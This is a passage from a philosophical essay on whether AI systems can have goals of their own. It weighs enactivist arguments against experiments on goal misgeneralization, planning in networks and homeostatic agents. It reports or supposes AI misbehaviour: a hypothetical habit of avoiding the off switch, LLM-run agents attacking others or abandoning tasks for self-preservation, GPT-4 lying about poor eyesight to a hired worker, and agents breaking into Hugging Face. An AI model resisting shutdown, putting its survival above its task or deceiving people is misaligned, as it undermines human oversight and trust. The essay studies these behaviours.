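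The standard of success would also differ. Mossio and colleagues identify the goals of a self-maintaining system with the states in which it can go on existing. By that standard, an agent trained to win at chess could lose every game without failing, as long as people kept paying to watch and this kept it running. On the selected-effects account, the parts that choose its moves could still have the function of winning.

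If the agent did maintain itself, the organizational account could give functions to tendencies that the agent's makers never wanted. A habit that stopped people from using the agent's off switch could have an organizational function simply because it kept the agent running, even if training had never favoured that habit. The switch itself would have an intended function, but using it would end the agent's self-maintenance, so it would have an organizational function only if its presence helped maintain the agent in some other way, perhaps by making customers willing to pay.

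## How strong is the enactivist objection?

On the organizational account, a part gets its function by helping to maintain a system that maintains it. Enactivists make a larger claim about the whole system. They think mind and goals arise from the way living things produce and maintain themselves, and several conclude that today's AI has no goals of its own.

### From self-production to goals

In the 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela argued that a cell is alive because it continually produces its own parts and membrane. They called this autopoiesis, or self-production.

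Maturana didn't think autopoiesis gave cells any purposes. An observer may describe a bacterium as looking for food, but in Maturana's view that purpose is only in the description. Varela later disagreed. In *Life after Kant*, Weber and Varela (2002) noted that since Kant, people had usually treated purpose in organisms as something the observer adds. They used autopoiesis to argue instead that an organism's purposes are its own.

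Di Paolo and Thompson (2012), in *The Enactive Approach*, describe how a scientist could tell whether a system has the right organization. She interferes with one process at a time and notes which others stop. If she changes the setting on an air conditioner, the room gets warmer or cooler, but if she unplugs it, temperature control ends altogether. Only the second result shows that one process depends on another. Suppose she finds a group in which every process depends on some other member and also supports some other member. Di Paolo and Thompson call such a group operationally closed. (The closure of constraints in the organizational account is a close relative.)

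Closure alone is too easy to achieve. Even the squares of a grid in some simple computer simulations form a closed network, because each stays at rest only if its neighbours do. Di Paolo and Thompson therefore add precariousness, which means that each process would stop without the rest of the network, whatever outside support remained. A living body is precarious because it is always breaking down and has to keep acting to keep itself from breaking down completely. This is supposed to make some things good for it and others bad. Sugar, for example, is food for a bacterium only because the bacterium has to rebuild itself and can use sugar to do so.

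Self-production alone still doesn't explain why one living state is worse than another, because a cell either goes on producing itself or dies. Suppose a bacterium dies when its energy store falls to 0. It is equally alive at 80 and at 10, so nothing yet makes 10 worse than 80. In 2005, Di Paolo filled this gap with adaptivity, a living thing's ability to detect that its condition is getting worse and to act before it fails. If the bacterium changes course when its store drops to 30 and settles down again at 60, it treats some states as better than others through its own behaviour.

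A programmer could simulate a cell by giving it an energy number that falls over time and deleting the cell when the number reaches 0. According to Di Paolo and Thompson, this would model a precarious system without being one, just as a model of a river isn't wet. The computer applies the rule for losing energy whatever the simulated cell does, whereas in a real cell nothing outside the process keeps the rules in place.

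### Does a loop point anywhere?

Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, argue against enactivists who derive an organism's aims from its circular organization, on the grounds that a circle, unlike an arrow, doesn't point anywhere. A bacterium's movements change what it senses, which in turn changes how it moves. An observer can start describing this loop with either one, but the loop itself has no first step and no part that is the goal of all the others.

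Enactivists answer that a bacterium responds to only some features of its surroundings, such as sugar, because of how its body works. But a candle flame is selective too, since it needs oxygen to keep burning and argon makes no difference to it, and nobody concludes that the flame wants oxygen. Villalobos and Ward allow that closure and selectivity might be enough together, but they ask for a reason to think so, given that neither is enough alone.

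They set adaptivity aside, although it is probably the best answer to them. A flame does nothing to correct a shortage of oxygen, whereas a hungry bacterium can change course. Such correction has a direction because it moves the system away from a limit. But if correction supplies the direction, it is no longer obvious that a system must be correcting threats to its own survival. A chess program whose king is exposed moves to protect it, and a coding agent whose repair fails a test tries another. An enactivist can reply that these corrections don't count because nothing is at stake for the program, but that only repeats the first premise of the argument from needs.

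Precariousness doesn't obviously create value either. Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023), in *Glamour muscles*, are sympathetic to the idea that living bodies differ from machines because they resist their own destruction, but they point out that whirlpools and soufflés also fall apart. In their view, the risk of destruction means something only to a system that has reasons to protect what it values. If so, the risk can't be what made the system value anything. An enactivist could reply that valuing and self-protection arise together. That may be true of bacteria, but it doesn't explain either one in terms of the other.

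### Jaeger's three differences

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, applies this tradition to AI by comparing organisms with algorithms. Organisms manufacture themselves, and their first goal, which nobody gave them, is to keep doing so. An algorithm can't spend energy to keep itself in existence. People can store it, erase it and load it again without affecting how well it works.

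Jaeger's next difference is embodiment. Engineers separate software from hardware so that the same program can run on many machines. In a cell, DNA carries the instructions for making the enzymes that read and copy it, as if a program built the computer that runs it. Putting software in a robot doesn't remove this difference, because engineers, not the software, make the robot's sensors and motors.

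The remaining difference is between what Jaeger calls small and large worlds. A chess program is in a small world, where the rules define every problem it could meet. An animal is in a large one, where information is scarce and often misleading, and it has to work out which problems matter before it can solve any.

The argument about goals depends mostly on self-manufacture. The separation of software from hardware explains why a program isn't precarious, but a program that can move between computers may still direct its behaviour at an outcome. Jaeger says that nothing is relevant to an algorithm because it doesn't produce itself, so his point about large worlds also depends partly on self-manufacture. His view that an algorithm's goals always come from people is harder to defend given the silence about shortcuts in Google's training run, which nobody had wanted.

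### Did the forecasts come true?

Jaeger also used these differences to predict what algorithms would be unable to do, and some of his predictions now look wrong. He expected AI to remain confined to symbols for the foreseeable future and to affect the world only through people. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without waiting for a person to carry out their commands.

Jaeger denied that algorithms could create anything or find new ways to represent what they know. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about the limits of computation. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, considered the construction in the proof completely new. This counts against Jaeger's claim about creativity. It doesn't count against what he wrote about large worlds,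 because a conjecture is a well-defined problem and he had already granted that algorithms could outdo people at long proofs.

Medical diagnosis is a better test of the latter, because a doctor has to decide which questions are worth asking. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes an AI system that chose its own questions and tests in simulated cases. It got 83 percent of the very hard cases right, compared with 36 percent for physicians who had reference materials. Each case had a known answer, so Jaeger could still call this a small world, although AI systems are handling increasingly complex worlds of this kind.

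These failures do limited damage to the argument about goals. Jaeger reasoned that only living things set their own goals, that general intelligence requires setting one's own goals, and that AI would therefore lack the abilities that make intelligence general. If AI turns out to have some of those abilities, either it has goals of its own or the abilities don't require them. An enactivist can choose the second answer and still claim that only living things have goals, but the claim then gives much less reason to expect any particular limit on what machines can do.

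### A robot that would rather do it tomorrow

In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Di Paolo told the journalist Amanda Gefter that an AI would need a body in order to care about its survival. The body would have to be an organization whose parts depend on one another and on exchanges with the outside, with nothing guaranteed, but it wouldn't have to look human.

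Di Paolo imagined a robot whose skills fade unless it uses them, but which overheats when it does. It has to manage its temperature and energy while maintaining the skills it needs to do so. If someone gave this robot a job, it might put the job off until the next day. Di Paolo used to ask his students whether they really wanted an autonomous robot, because it would probably refuse to go to Mars. He said that a system that intrinsically cared "would care more fundamentally about existing" than about completing other people's goals.

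Gefter adds that with today's chatbots, what a model says "has no bearing on what it is". That is true of chatbots as they are usually run, but not of a model that developers keep training on its own text, or an agent that has to pay for its own computers.

She also concludes that self-preservation has to be a system's core goal and can't be a subgoal, which is what Geoffrey Hinton suggests it is elsewhere in the essay. This doesn't follow from what Di Paolo told her. He described what a system would put first if it cared about existing for its own sake. A system that doesn't care about that might still act to keep itself running because of something else it is doing. A courier might likewise work hard to keep an old van running until the last parcel is delivered, then gladly scrap it.

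### Three tests for a language model

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) examines language models in more technical detail. It starts from a rough definition of an agent as a system that does something by itself according to some goals or norms, and derives three conditions from it. Individuality means that the system produces or at least sustains itself, and so marks itself off from its surroundings. Normativity means that this process makes some outcomes good or bad for the system. Interactional asymmetry means that the system is the source of what it does. For example, when a nurse turns a hospital patient over in bed, the patient benefits from the movement but hasn't acted.

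| Condition | How a bacterium meets it | Verdict on language models |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality | It builds its own parts and membrane | Fails: people build and maintain the model |
| Normativity | Its need to survive makes sugar good and poison bad | Fails: the goals and the measure of error come from outside |
| Interactional asymmetry | It controls its own swimming towards sugar | Partly met: a prompt sets it going, but its outputs can steer its later steps |

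A language model may partly meet the asymmetry condition, because it reads its own earlier words as it writes. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a model answering a prompt to something rolling downhill. They say that adding memory, tools and planning lets the model reshape the hill as it rolls, but they don't think this makes it a genuine agent unless it also meets the other two conditions.

The enactivists' verdict on individuality is hard to dispute for a model that only answers questions. Their case on normativity is weaker. They say that a model can find mistakes in its answer when asked, but never detects them unprompted. Yet they also report that developers now build planning and self-evaluation into "reasoning" models. A model that goes back to fix a step before giving its answer has responded to an error without anyone pointing it out. They could answer that this habit comes from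 training, but children also learn to check their work from parents and teachers, and the habit is still their own.

Barandiaran and Almendros's stronger reason is that the measure of error used in training has nothing to do with keeping the model going. This is true, but it counts against the model having goals of its own only if norms have to come from self-maintenance. They adopt that view from the enactive tradition, so their tests show what it implies for language models but aren't independent evidence for it. They don't conclude that the models are harmless, and they criticize people who dismiss the models as simple statistical machines for overlooking what the models can do.

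### Goals that work against survival

Even if every goal in nature belongs to something that maintains itself, it doesn't follow that every possible goal does. Before people built balloons and aeroplanes, everything that could fly had a living body, but flight doesn't require one. Enactivists would reply that the comparison misses their point, because self-maintenance explains what makes an outcome a success or a failure for the system, rather than just accompanying goals. If they are right, survival should supply the standard of success for the goals that organisms actually have.

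Some of those goals work against survival. A worker honeybee that stings a bear usually dies. Jaeger says in a footnote that inclusive fitness explains most such cases. Inclusive fitness counts an animal's own offspring and its effect on the reproduction of its relatives, who share many of its genes. So the bee stings because stinging helped the relatives of earlier bees. That is a good explanation, but it relies on past selection, a standard Jaeger has borrowed from a rival theory, and the bee's maintenance of herself plays no part in it.

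An enactivist could say instead that the colony is the self-maintaining system, much as Saborido and colleagues treat a line of donkeys as one system. The bee's sting would then succeed by the colony's standard. But an individual can then have a goal whose standard comes from the survival of something larger. A chatbot that helps keep a company in business would be in a similar position, even if nothing it did helped maintain the chatbot itself.

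Jaeger admits that inclusive fitness doesn't explain human suicide, but replies that overcoming the survival instinct takes considerable effort. This shows that the instinct is strong, but a goal that overcomes the instinct can hardly get its standard of success from it. The same is true in less extreme cases. A hunger striker who gives in and eats is safer than before, but has failed at what she was trying to do.

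Enactivists' best reply is that only a self-maintaining being can have goals, even if those goals don't serve its survival. This allows for the hunger striker's goals, because she is alive. But survival then no longer explains what counts as success for her, and that explanation was the main reason to think that goals require self-maintenance. The remaining evidence is that the things we know to have goals are alive. Before aircraft, the things known to fly were alive too, but that didn't mean machines couldn't fly.

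Many ordinary goals neither help nor threaten survival. A mathematician who wants to finish a proof has failed if line 40 contains a gap, and her need to stay alive doesn't make the gap a mistake. Even if she lives on her salary, a flawed proof that no one checks would earn her the same amount. Di Paolo and Thompson's norm covers "flourishing" as well as continued existence, and a finished proof could be part of her flourishing. But it seems to count as flourishing because she already cares about proofs, so flourishing can't be what gave her the goal.

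### Habits instead of metabolism

The most flexible enactivists try to get from metabolism to mathematics in stages. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, start from habits. A habit gets stronger each time an animal acts on it, which they compare to water carving a riverbed deeper, so that more water follows it. They say a single habit is more like a parasite than a self, but habits that depend on one another can form a web that the animal maintains by living as it does. The most general goal is then to maintain this whole pattern of behaviour. The body supports the pattern, but maintaining it isn't the same as keeping the body alive.

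More specific goals are nested under the general one. Barandiaran and Rama describe someone at a party who wants ginger ale in a particular glass because this drink is part of who he is. If there is none in the refrigerator, he tries the pantry, then a shop, then a café. The mathematician's proof would likewise be part of being a mathematician. This explains her motives much better than survival did. It still doesn't fully explain what makes line 40 wrong, since an error that nobody noticed might not disturb her life as a mathematician. If her identity includes caring whether proofs are correct, then line 40 fails the standard of correctness, while her identity explains why she cares about that standard.

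Their main case study has the same feature. An adult hides a toy at place A several times, and a baby of 8 to 12 months finds it each time. The adult then hides it at place B while the baby watches, and after a few seconds the baby searches at A again. Barandiaran and Rama explain the mistake as a clash between a habit of going to A and a weaker tendency to go where the toy just went. But they could call it a mistake just by saying that the baby was trying to get the toy.

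They also propose signs of goal-directed behaviour. The behaviour should start because of the goal, adjust to disturbances and switch methods when blocked. After a failure, the agent should try something different or give up in a way that affects what it does next. Repeating the same move regardless of the result, like a chatbot stuck on one sentence, counts against having a goal. A coding agent that tries a second repair when the first fails its tests, and then reports what it couldn't fix, shows most of these signs. But Barandiaran and Rama hold that an artefact whose goal is assigned by designers or users lacks genuine purpose, however well it pursues that goal, unless its behaviour belongs to a precarious web of its own.

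A trained policy might have something like such a web while it is still learning. In the earlier example of a model that repairs programs, running the program first raised the success rate from 30 to 80 percent. Suppose a success earns 1 point and each run subtracts 0.05. Running the program and reading the error message together earn 0.75 on average, compared with 0.30 for editing straight away, so training strengthens both habits. If the model ran the program but ignored the message, it would earn only 0.25, and training would weaken the habit of running it. The habit of reading messages also depends on the habit of running the program, because without a run there is no message to read. Weight decay would then slowly erase the unused ability.

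Each habit therefore lasts only while the other does, and both last because the model acts on them. This falls short of a personal identity. Developers also supply the reward and the training program, but an animal's habits likewise depend on a brain that they didn't build, though they do help feed it. Beaulieu and Kriegman think that a program that can't move through physical space might, under the right conditions, be more embodied than a walking robot if it helped build and preserve itself. So it would be hasty to rule out a trained policy just because it has no metabolism.

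Once training stops, unused habits no longer fade. On the flexible view, the policy would then lose any goals its web of habits had given it, even though it would still run programs and read error messages exactly as before.

Something precarious can still form within a single conversation. The Qwen model's "ghost in the machine" character lasted only while its stored states from earlier turns were intact. The ordinary assistant character doesn't depend on such states, because training built it into the weights. If precariousness is what matters, the ghost is a better candidate for having goals of its own than the assistant that repairs programs.

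## What do experiments show about systems with and without needs?

Experiments can show whether a network with nothing to maintain still directs its behaviour at an outcome when conditions change, and whether giving a machine something to maintain makes a difference, though they can't settle what "goal" ought to mean.

### An agent that runs past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and has to dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and the researchers then moved it. Reaching the coin earned 10 points and ended the level, and nothing else earned points. The levels varied too much for the network to memorize a route.

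When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged enemies competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. They contrast it with the more familiar failure in which an agent gets stuck or acts at random.

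Even an agent that can't see the coin will often run into it by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later test in which an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent. Even that small lead may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

The failure is fairly easy to prevent if someone foresees it. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and found that an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere.

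Training may not correct the failure if the revealing cases are very rare. Suppose the coin is somewhere unusual in one level in 1,000. An agent that always runs right loses at most 0.1 percent of the average reward, so correcting it would barely improve its training results. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that such failures are possible when training approximately maximizes average reward, but impossible when it approximately minimizes the worst-case shortfall from the best possible reward. In small grid worlds, existing methods designed to minimize this shortfall were more robust, though they didn't always find the policy the theory calls for.

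The CoinRun agent might have learned to head for the wall rather than to move right, since every training level ended at a wall. To test this, the researchers made a wall that the agent could pass through, and it ran straight through all 114 times it got there. But the training method also used a second component, the critic, which estimates future reward and guides changes to the policy. The critic gave its highest estimates to positions just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, even though they were trained together.

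These tests show what the policy tends to do, but its function is as disputable as that of the frog's detector. An agent that runs past the coin is malfunctioning if its function is to reach the coin, but it is working perfectly if its function is to move right, even though its makers wanted something else. Moving the coin after training can't settle which function it has, because both answers depend on how the agent was trained, and that stays the same.

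The evidence that the agent had a goal is stronger, though it leaves some doubt about which goal. The agent reached the end of many levels by different routes, and kept doing so when this no longer earned a reward. Its training also rewarded whole levels rather than single moves, so the agent plausibly meets Butlin's criterion, even though it had no energy to conserve or body to repair.

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to open chests, each of which used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed those it already had. It had come to pursue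 keys, a means of opening chests, even when they no longer served that end.

### Preferences that training didn't require

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a general pattern in 108 agents that had learned to find objects in small mazes. The objects came in three colours and four shapes. Some agents learned to find one object, such as a red cross, while others were then trained on a second goal. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which it reached first. They tested 276 pairs, including colours and shapes that the agents had never encountered.

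This training did not require an agent to have consistent preferences among unfamiliar objects. It could have preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. To test for consistency, Brown and Young used the agent's choices in three quarters of the pairs to give each object a score, like a chess player's rating. In 89.7 percent of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

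Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Preferences from the first stage lasted through the second, even when the second stage no longer rewarded them. If the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could leave an agent with quite different preferences. So the last goal in training is an unreliable guide to what an agent will pursue. Large language models may develop differently from these small networks in simple mazes, but developers train them in several stages too.

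The closest recent counterpart in a language model is less direct. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* gave OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B a text grid and asked it to reach a particular square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and succeeded every time. When the door was removed, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In another grid, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model took the key 67.3 percent of the time, and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grid without a key.

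GPT-OSS-20B's behavior looks like a milder form of the key-hoarding agent's. But the researchers gave the model its goal in a prompt, whereas the CoinRun agent acquired its goal in training. The attraction to keys might come from training, from stories and games in which keys are worth having, or from the prompt's explanation of what keys do. The experiment shows that an irrelevant object can distract a language model from its goal, but not that training gave the model a goal of collecting keys.

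### Plans inside a puzzle-solver

Behaviour alone may not show whether such agents do more than follow rules of thumb, like "go right, and jump when there is a gap". In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore looked inside a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. A careless push can trap a box against a wall and make the puzzle impossible, so it helps to look ahead. The network had no built-in model of the game or procedure for searching through moves. It learned by reinforcement learning over 250 million steps.

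Bush and colleagues first trained linear probes, simple classifiers that extract information from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. They were much more accurate than similar probes given only the board. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, and the network sometimes replaced a route that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait for five moves before acting, the routes became more accurate.

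The routes could still have been a by-product, like the noise of the heart, so the researchers altered them. They built levels with a short route, which the agent would normally take, and a long one. They added the pattern that the probes associated with "never" to the network's activity along the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. The table shows how often this made the agent solve the level by the long route, compared with adding random patterns of similar strength.

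| What the researchers redirected, and where in the network | Probe's pattern | Random pattern |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's path, first layer | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| The agent's path, last layer | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's path, first layer | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| A box's path, last layer | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random patterns varied widely, but in the last layer the difference was large in both cases. The internal routes therefore help determine what the agent does many moves later. They became readable during training around when the agent began to benefit from extra time to compute, as one would expect if it used them to plan.

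This is good evidence against the view that "it is trying to get the box to the target" is only a convenient way of talking. Some philosophers required a goal-directed system to represent the outcome it pursues, and this network seems to do so. The network's layers have the same layout as the board, which probably made its plans easier to form and to find. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a network with a different design and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether networks in general learn to plan. The experiment doesn't rule out the view that the network plans but the goal belongs to its makers.

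### Measuring goal-directedness

A poor performance may mean that a system lacks ability, not that it lacks a goal. To separate the two, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

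In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement was slightly off. Suppose random choices give a tower of 15 centimetres on average, the model could reach 19 given how accurately it measures single blocks, and it actually reaches 18. Its goal-directedness is then (18 − 15) / (19 − 15), or 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measurements allow.

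Most of the models scored below 1. They measured a block many times when that was the whole task, but fewer times when they needed the result to build something. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then continued without taking them. Encouraging a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The models' ranking stayed roughly the same across tasks, which suggests the score reflects something stable about each model. Everitt and colleagues tested them in the spring of 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about today's much stronger models.

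The score covers only the goal in the prompt. A model trained to keep its answers short might put brevity ahead of that goal and stop measuring. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this, and compare it to an animal that balances a task against saving energy. A low score could therefore mean that a model pursues no outcome strongly, or that it is pursuing a different one.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to measure goal-directedness without naming a goal in advance. They asked whether a policy looks more like one optimized for a randomly chosen reward or one picked at random. If a classifier gives the first answer a probability of 0.8, the policy's goal-directedness is 0.8/0.2, or 4. In artificial worlds with ten states, policies that kept returning to the same state tended to score low, and those that could reach many states tended to score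 high. They then adapted the method to the language model Llama-2-7B, where the classifier learned to distinguish models trained with feedback on a single word of each text from models trained with feedback on every word. However, it isn't obvious that sparser feedback gives a text predictor more of a goal.

Xu and Rivera based their measure on Dennett's view of goals, and MacDermott (2024) also gives that view a mathematical form in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that no such measure can be objective, because tests of behaviour depend on how the researcher defines goals and agents, and tests of internal states depend on what the researcher takes those states to mean.

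Researchers must choose a definition before they can measure anything, and the same systems may rank differently under different definitions, but the choice doesn't determine the result. Bush and colleagues decided what to look for in the Sokoban network, and they could still have found that altering it made no difference.

### Robots and networks with needs

In *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000), Di Paolo gave simulated robots a simple kind of internal stability. Each artificial neuron had a normal range of activity, and its connections became easier to change whenever its activity left that range. An evolutionary procedure favoured robots that approached a series of lights while keeping their neurons in range.

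Di Paolo then swapped left and right in the robots' vision. At first they could no longer approach the lights. In most cases this also pushed neurons out of range, so the connections began to change. After a long period of failure, the robots approached the lights again. They also recovered from large changes in the strength of their sensors and motors. Di Paolo called these results promising but preliminary.

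A robot in this state could have settled into any habit that kept its neurons calm. It probably went back to approaching lights because evolution had selected for calm neurons and approaching lights together, and so favoured robots whose neurons were calm when they approached lights. If so, selection supplied the goal, and the need for stability helped the robot recover it.

*Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) defines reward in terms of bodily needs. In its model, an animal has internal variables, such as temperature and blood sugar, each with an ideal value. The animal's drive measures how far these variables are from their ideal values, and the reward for an outcome is how much it reduces the drive.

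In the simplest case Keramati and Gutkin's formula allows, there is only one variable, and the drive is the square of its distance from its ideal value. An animal 5 units short of sugar then has a drive of 25. A meal that supplies 2 units leaves it 3 short, with a drive of 9, so the reward is 16. For an animal only 2 units short, the same meal gives a reward of 4. For an animal that is already full, the meal raises the drive from 0 to 4, so the reward is −4. This fits the fact that food is more rewarding to a hungry animal.

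Keramati and Gutkin proved that seeking such rewards is the same as keeping the body stable, as long as later rewards count for less. If time passes in separate steps, the result comes down to one equation:

total discounted reward = starting drive − (1 − discount) × discounted sum of later drives

The animal can't change its starting drive, so it gets the most reward by keeping the later drives low. Suppose the discount is 0.9 and the drive starts at 5. If the drive falls to 3, then to 0, and stays there, the total reward is 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7. If it first rises to 8, then falls to 0 and stays there, the total is −3 + 0.9 × 8 = 4.2. Without discounting, both totals would be 5, and the animal would have no reason to avoid the dangerous detour.

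A system can also stay stable by acting before anything is wrong. Alcohol injections lower an animal's body temperature. In an earlier experiment, a signal preceded each injection, and the drop in temperature shrank over eight days. When the signal then came without the alcohol, the animals' temperature rose above normal, which suggests that their bodies had learned to prepare for the drop. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learned to do the same.

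Their model only requires a variable to have a preferred value. If a programmer renamed blood sugar "points" and left the numbers alone, the agent would learn the same behaviour. Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, thought that earlier work on artificial homeostasis, including Di Paolo's robots, was similarly arbitrary. The designers had chosen some values and labelled them "homeostatic", but a system's operation didn't suffer if it failed to maintain them.

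Man and colleagues therefore built a network whose mistakes could affect its own ability to learn. It classified pictures of handwritten digits. Accepting a digit from 0 to 4 lowered the network's learning rate (the step size in gradient descent), and accepting one from 5 to 9 raised it. At regular intervals, such as every 100 digits, the program tested the network on recent examples with the old learning rate and with the new one, and accepted the digit only if the new rate gave better accuracy.

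Man and colleagues then made the task unstable by swapping labels, so that every picture of a 0 might suddenly count as a 9. With no swaps, an ordinary network with a fixed learning rate was slightly more accurate than the self-regulating one. With 500 swaps in each pass through the data, the ordinary network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the self-regulating network kept improving. Man and colleagues didn't compare it with more advanced methods that engineers already use to adjust learning rates.

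The self-regulating network is less vulnerable than Man and colleagues suggest. According to their published pseudocode, a digit's effect depends on the label the network gives it, not on the correct label. A network that misread a 9 as a 2 would therefore get the lower learning rate for a 2 instead of the higher one for a 9. Although the network affects its own future, the program evaluates each change by the network's accuracy on labels that people supplied, so the standard of success still comes from outside.

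More recent work often requires a "vulnerable" body. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) defines an agent as vulnerable when its condition affects its ability to maintain that condition. A robot whose motors weaken as its battery drains is vulnerable in this sense, because the longer it waits, the harder it is to reach the charger. Such a robot is more like a living body than a variable with a preferred value is.

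### Did the needs add goals?

If goals come from needs, a learning agent with needs should be able to direct its behaviour at outcomes in a way that an otherwise similar agent without them can't. A good test would compare two robots with the same network and learning rule. One would earn reward for keeping its battery charged and the other for stacking cups, with the tasks equally long and difficult. Researchers could then block each robot's usual way of doing its task, change the value of the outcome, and look for plans inside the network. If only the robot rewarded for charging its battery adapted or planned ahead, that would be evidence that needs contribute to goal-directed behaviour.

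The experiments so far suggest a more modest role for needs, which seem to change which goals a system learns and how well it pursues them. The CoinRun and Sokoban agents had no needs, but they reached outcomes by varied routes, and the Sokoban agent planned. Needs had important effects in the experiments that included them, where internal variables changed which outcomes earned reward, when they earned it, and how well a system recovered from disruption.

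Needs could produce further goals. *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents* (2024) proposes that curiosity might emerge in an agent that learns to keep itself stable, because exploring helps it find what it needs. This is plausible, but an agent whose goal is to open chests also has a reason to explore, so curiosity could emerge from almost any difficult goal.

Rewarding an agent for satisfying its needs can also fail to produce useful behaviour. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) describes an agent in a maze with artificial needs to see new views, pick things up and open things. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows until the agent does something to relieve it. The drive is the sum of their squares, so it starts at 0.75. The agent can also choose an action that resets all the needs to zero without solving the maze. Under Keramati and Gutkin's equation, choosing this action at the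 start earns the full 0.75, and repeating it keeps the drive at zero. The agent can't earn more from its needs any other way, so they give it no reason to look for the way out.

An animal that could switch off its hunger would still starve, but nothing happens to the agent in the maze except that the number changes. An enactivist can therefore say that none of these machines has real needs, for the same reason that a simulated cell isn't really precarious. That reply is fair, but it means the experiments can't support enactivism either, because none of them tested a machine that would really fall apart if it stopped maintaining itself.

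### Starvation in a simulated world

Language models have no bodily needs, but researchers can have them control simulated agents that need energy. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) had eight models control agents on a 30-by-30 grid. An agent used 2 units of energy when it moved and 1 when it stayed put, and it gained 50 when it found a food source. An agent that ran out of energy died. Agents could also share energy, reproduce, or kill others and take their energy. The prompt included these rules but no instruction to survive.

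Most agents looked for food sensibly, and those run by GPT-4o-mini reproduced without being told to. In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. Agents run by GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 percent of trials, and those run by two Gemini models attacked in 50 percent. Agents run by the other five models never attacked, and those run by one of the five, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared energy in 83.3 percent of trials. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that stronger models are more aggressive, but agents run by GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked.

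The researchers then added one sentence telling the model that it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 percent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50 percent. The published averages are consistent with six trials in each condition, which would mean GPT-4o went from five attacks to one. By a standard statistical test, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time. The result is suggestive, but confirming it would take many more trials.

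In another test, Masumori and Ikegami prompted agents to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. Nearly all the agents obeyed when the path was safe. When poison lay in the way, four of the eight models obeyed in only a third of trials, while three obeyed every time. Masumori and Ikegami see the disobedience as self-preservation overriding the task. But the prompt included a warning that an agent stepping on poison would soon die, so an agent might have turned back because it predicted that it would never reach the treasure.

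Energy in this world is a property of the character, not the model. When an agent starves, the program removes it from the grid, but GPT-4o's weights don't change. The setup also encourages a survival story. Eating, sharing, killing and reproducing are almost the only actions listed, the instructions say that an agent without energy will "die", and the model has to describe its "thoughts and feelings". Masumori and Ikegami did find similar behaviour with milder wording than "kill", however. They trace the behaviour to human writing, which is full of reasoning about survival. They call the results evidence of genuine survival instincts, but leave open whether the models have formed goals or are matching patterns.

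In her Quanta Magazine essay, Gefter criticizes some better-known tests on different grounds. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has often described how GPT-4, unable to solve a visual puzzle meant to keep out bots, hired a person online and pretended to have poor eyesight. According to the transcripts Gefter read, researchers had told the model to hire someone, given it an account and a false name, and reminded it of the plan when it lost track, though the model made up the excuse about its eyesight itself.

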